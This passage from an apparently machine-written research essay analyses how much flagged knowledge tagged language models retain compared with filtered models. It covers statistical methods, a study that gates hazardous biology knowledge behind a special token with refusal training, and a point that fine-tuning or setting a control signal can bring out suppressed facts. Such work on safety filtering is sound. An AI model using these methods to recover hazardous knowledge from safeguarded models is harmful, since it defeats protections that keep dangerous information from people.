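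In *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on six collections of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles, with or without extra context in front of each document. The model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.390 on questions about these texts both before and after ordinary fine-tuning, so $U - F$ is zero if the original model is used in place of a filtered one. The versions trained with context scored 0.382 and 0.395, but their retention is undefined because ordinary fine-tuning produced no measurable gain to compare them with.

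When the difference is large, the standard error of retention is approximately

$$\text{SE}(R) \approx \frac{1}{U-F}\sqrt{s_T^2 + R^2 s_U^2 + (1-R)^2 s_F^2},$$

where $s_T$, $s_U$ and $s_F$ are the standard errors of the three scores. With 1,000 questions, the invented scores in the table give these 95% intervals:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Retention under the clean tag | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.31 |
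| Retention under elicitation | 0.81 | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Gap | 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.79 |

This calculation treats the scores as independent, but all the models answer the same questions, and a hard question tends to lower every score. A bootstrap accounts for this. The researcher draws 1,000 questions at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates all six scores and the gap from them. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps is the 95% interval. If each disease has several questions, the researcher should draw diseases instead of questions, because several wordings of one fact are not independent evidence.

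A bootstrap over questions doesn't cover the variation between training runs. The researcher can also resample the runs, but with three runs per treatment, each treatment has only ten possible combinations, so the interval will probably be too narrow. Reporting the retention for each set of runs at least shows how much it varies.

If $U - F$ is small, Fieller's method is safer than the approximate formula. For each retention value $r$, the researcher calculates $T - rU - (1-r)F$, which should be zero if $r$ is correct. The interval contains every $r$ for which the result is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. With scores of 34%, 31% and 33% on 1,000 questions, the interval includes every value of $r$. In that case the researcher should report the three scores and leave out the ratio.

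Averaging retention over groups of facts can make it unstable again. Suppose the tagged lead is 3 points and the unfiltered lead is 2 on rare facts, a retention of 1.5, while the leads on common facts are 48 and 60, a retention of 0.8. The average is 1.15, which suggests that the tagged model knows more than the unfiltered one. Adding up the leads before dividing gives 51/62, or 0.82, which is more sensible because the rare facts carry little weight.

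### When prompts, probes and fine-tuning disagree

The formula also works for probes and fine-tuning. In the split-facts test, all three models get the same fine-tuning and are then scored on the untaught facts. In the earlier example, the tagged model scored 55% and the filtered model 13%. If an unfiltered model scored 60%, retention would be (55 − 13)/(60 − 13) = 42/47, or about 0.89.

Suppose prompts give a retention of 0.30 for the same model and a fact probe gives 0.70. The researcher shouldn't average these with the fine-tuning result. If the controls rule out guessing and new learning, the fine-tuning result shows that the model retained most of the flagged knowledge and that the prompts failed to bring it out. A low result from one method does little to weaken a well-controlled high result from another, because a method can fail for many reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

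In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents labelled with one of five quality ratings, from low to high. On a set of short Python tasks, one model scored 49.6% without a label in the prompt and only 21.8% with the "high" label. The label made the model choose more descriptive function names, and 58.3% of its programs used a name the automatic tests did not recognise. When the prompt supplied the first line of each function, including its name, the model scored 52.1% without a label and 59.4% with the "high" label. A researcher relying on the original test would have concluded that the label hid the model's programming ability, but the score fell because the function names had changed.

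If prompts under the flag tag give high retention but fine-tuning under the clean tag gives low retention, the model still has the knowledge. The fine-tuning may have used a poor learning rate, or it may not have weakened the link between the flag tag and the facts.

A high result from a probe alone needs more careful interpretation. With the filtered models of Rathi and Radford, a concept probe would make $U - F$ close to zero, so the researcher needs a fact probe. If the fact probe succeeds where prompts and fine-tuning fail, the activations carry information about the answers, but this does not show that the model can use that information to answer questions.

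When every method gives a low result for the tagged model, the random-tag control can help explain why, since it should retain nearly everything. If the same methods give high results for the control, the tagged model probably either learned less or stored the facts in a way that is hard to reach. If they give low results for the control too, either the methods don't work on models trained with tags, or tags of any kind interfere with learning.

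As with the grid of prompts, the researcher should choose the best method on half the facts and report its retention on the other half.

### The closest published measurement

As of December 2026, no published study appears to directly compare flagged knowledge in matched tagged and filtered models. The closest, *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026), continued the pretraining of finished chat models on biology text, with a special token in front of the sentences that scored highest for hazard. It then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent.

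| Model | Accuracy before treatment | With the token | Without the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 79.2% | 80.4% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 69.8% | 70.7% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 75.8% | 72.9% | 9.9% |

There is no filtered model here, so the calculation uses the guessing rate of 25% in place of a filtered model's score. Retention with the token is then 1.02 for Qwen and Llama, and 0.94 for Phi-4. A filtered model might score about 34% on this test, as those in *Deep Ignorance* did. Using that figure changes these values by only about 0.01.

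Retention without the token would be negative (about −0.27 for Qwen) because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Qwen refused 86.3% of the questions and got 10.1% right, which is about three quarters of those it did not refuse. The low score therefore reflects refusals and is a poor measure of what the model knows.

These models had learned biology before the token was introduced, so the experiment shows that a token can control access to knowledge, but it doesn't show that a model learns facts equally well from tagged text. The fine-tuning also included answers to 2,000 hazardous questions, so the scores with the token may partly reflect new learning.

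In a further test, Lee and colleagues gave additional refusal training to one model treated with the token and to another that had only been trained to refuse. Without the token, both then gave almost no correct written answers (1.3% and 0.6%). With the token, the first scored 43.6%, slightly above the original chat model's 42.7%, while the second scored 0.5%. Both had started from the same chat model, so the second almost certainly still held much of the knowledge. Adding the token did not raise its score because it had never learned to respond to the token.

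### An indirect estimate

Without a direct comparison, the best available argument has two steps. Unfiltered models know more flagged facts than filtered ones. If a tagged model learns those facts about as well as an unfiltered model does, it must lead the filtered model by about as much. Rewriting the formula shows how far the estimate depends on that premise:

$$R = 1 - \frac{U - T}{U - F}.$$

In the completion test of *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model scored 11.9 points higher than one filtered model. A tagged model that fell 2 points short of the unfiltered one would have a retention of 0.83. In Anthropic's paired comparison the difference was only 2.9 points, so the same shortfall would give a retention of 0.31. "About as well" therefore has to mean a shortfall that is small compared with the effect of filtering.

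### Factual learning with a context in front

The most direct evidence for the premise comes from the same 2024 experiments on conditional fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 models on 13 medical textbooks, one after another. In some versions, they put a context before each passage: a line naming the subject, a random string, or a set of vectors fitted to the textbook. They excluded the context from the loss. They then tested the models without the context, using five solved examples and 500 multiple-choice questions per textbook. The retention figures below use the original model in place of a filtered one.

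| Training on the textbooks | 7 billion parameters | Retention | 13 billion parameters | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 | 59.2% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.3% | 1 | 65.3% | 1 |
| Subject line in front | 60.5% | 1.03 | 65.2% | 0.98 |
| Random string in front | 60.1% | 0.97 | 65.2% | 0.98 |
| Fitted vectors in front | 60.7% | 1.06 | 65.6% | 1.05 |

Retention is close to 1 in every case. With 6,500 questions and a lead of 6.8 points, the smaller model's retention has a margin of error of about ±0.25, or somewhat less because all the versions answered the same questions.

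Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting what the model learns from a passage $x$ with topic $c$:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(x \mid c) + \log p(c).$$

Ordinary fine-tuning raises both terms, so the model learns medical facts and also comes to expect medical text everywhere. When a context precedes the training text, the model links that expectation to the context. The model's knowledge of the facts is mostly in the other term and depends on the preceding words of the passage. A question about anatomy provides similar words, so the model can answer it without the context.

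The result supports the premise that a model can learn facts normally from tagged text, but it is a poor guide to how a model behaves under a clean tag. Every passage in a textbook had the same context and no other text had a contrasting one, so the models, unlike a tagged model, never learned that medical facts are out of place after a clean tag. They also began with a good deal of medical knowledge, and their training text was tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

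### Filtering against tagging in Introspective X Training

Cui and colleagues tested the premise on a larger scale, though with quality labels and mostly with tests of skill. They took a model of 7.5 billion parameters, already trained on 95 billion tokens, and continued its training on a mixed corpus of about 106 billion. In one version, the mathematics and code documents, about 22% of the training tokens, had quality labels. Tested without a label, this version averaged 46.8% over eight benchmarks, the same as the version trained without labels. On MMLU, a broad quiz of academic knowledge, the two scored 49.2% and 48.9%. Training with labels had therefore not noticeably reduced what the model could do without one in the prompt. With the best label in the prompt, the labelled version's average over the eight benchmarks rose to 53.1%.

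Cui and colleagues also compared filtering with tagging on a mathematics corpus. One model trained only on documents with the top quality rating, another on the top two ratings, and a third on the top three. At equal compute, keeping more of the lower-rated documents gave better scores on two sets of mathematics problems, and the advantage grew with more training. The model restricted to the top rating began to worsen after about $10^{21}$ operations, which they attribute to overfitting on too few documents.

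The experiment suggests that models learn something useful from low-rated documents when those documents are labelled as low-rated. However, every set had labels, including the filtered ones, with no unlabelled versions for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of labels from that of more text. The larger models of Mohri and colleagues gained a similar advantage from unfiltered text without labels, so more varied text could explain the whole effect. The benchmarks also tested mathematical skill, which a model can learn from many documents, rather than facts that appear only in the discarded ones.

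A single model can score very differently under different tags. After training on the mathematics corpus, the labelled model got 52.1% of school-level word problems right with the "medium" label and 28.7% with the "low" label. The low label is the nearest equivalent of a flag tag, but it lowered the score because it prompted the model to write like the worst documents in the corpus. A flag tag for medical text should raise the score on medical questions. A researcher studying a quality filter should therefore test every tag rather than assume that the flag tag brings out the most knowledge.

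### How the premise could fail

**The model may recall some facts only under the flag tag.** In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a web address on every document scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions when the prompt had no address, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training. If we use a guessing rate of 25% in place of a filtered model's score, its retention is only 0.21. A model that spent the last 10% of its training without addresses scored 44.1%. That phase was probably too short to teach most of the missing science, so the first model probably had much of the knowledge but couldn't use it without an address. Such a result lowers retention without a tag and widens the gap, but it doesn't mean the model failed to learn.

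The choice of address still mattered after the final phase without addresses. With no solved examples, the model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when they followed a trivia site's address and 53.6% when they followed the address of the forum 4chan. A tagged model that had learned every flagged fact could therefore still perform worse than the unfiltered model if the researcher supplied an unsuitable tag. The researcher might not detect this problem from the loss on untagged text, as the earlier grammar experiment showed.

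**The tag may change how the model uses flagged text.** Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* that a model learns to predict each token and also uses it to predict later ones. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training corpus with plausible but wrong words and measured how much this raised the model's loss on clean text. Removing the training loss on the wrong words did not reduce this increase. Keeping that loss but marking the wrong words in the input reduced the increase by about 40%, because the model learned to use those words differently when predicting later text.

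A flag tag could have a similar effect. The tagged model would still learn to predict "ulvarin" after "Doctors treat Corran fever with", but it might rely less on that sentence when predicting a clean sentence later on the page. It would then learn the fact but fewer of the connections between flagged and unflagged text. The effect may not carry over, because the marked words in the experiment were errors worth discounting, while accurate medical sentences are useful context. Yuan and colleagues also measured loss on clean text, not recall of facts.

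**Someone measuring the gap may be unable to set the tag.** Castillo and colleagues' separate control channel resisted adversarial prompts that defeated ordinary steering methods. The researchers tested control of the output, not retained knowledge, so the weights could still contain facts that no prompt brings out. In that case, someone who can only write prompts would measure a small gap, while someone who can set the control signal or fine-tune the weights would measure a much larger one.

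### A rough estimate of the real gap

For a tagged model that has learned flagged facts from ordinary pretraining, retention under good elicitation is probably between 0.8 and 1. This is a judgement from partial evidence. The textbook experiments gave values close to 1, and the quality labels did not lower the average benchmark score. In the completion test of *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model led the two filtered models by 11.9 and 9.5 points. With retention between 0.8 and 1, a tagged model would lead them by roughly 8 to 12 points.

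The size of the gap then depends mostly on retention under the clean tag, which nobody has measured for facts. If the clean tag suppressed facts as strongly as it suppressed toxic language in the experiments by Korbak's group, retention would be below 0.1 and the gap would be between about 0.7 and 1. If the model produced facts by default as readily as models did in the textbook experiments, the gap would be close to zero. The larger gap seems more likely for facts that appear only in flagged documents, because the tagged model learns to assign those documents a low probability after a clean tag. The gap should be smaller for facts that also appear in clean text.
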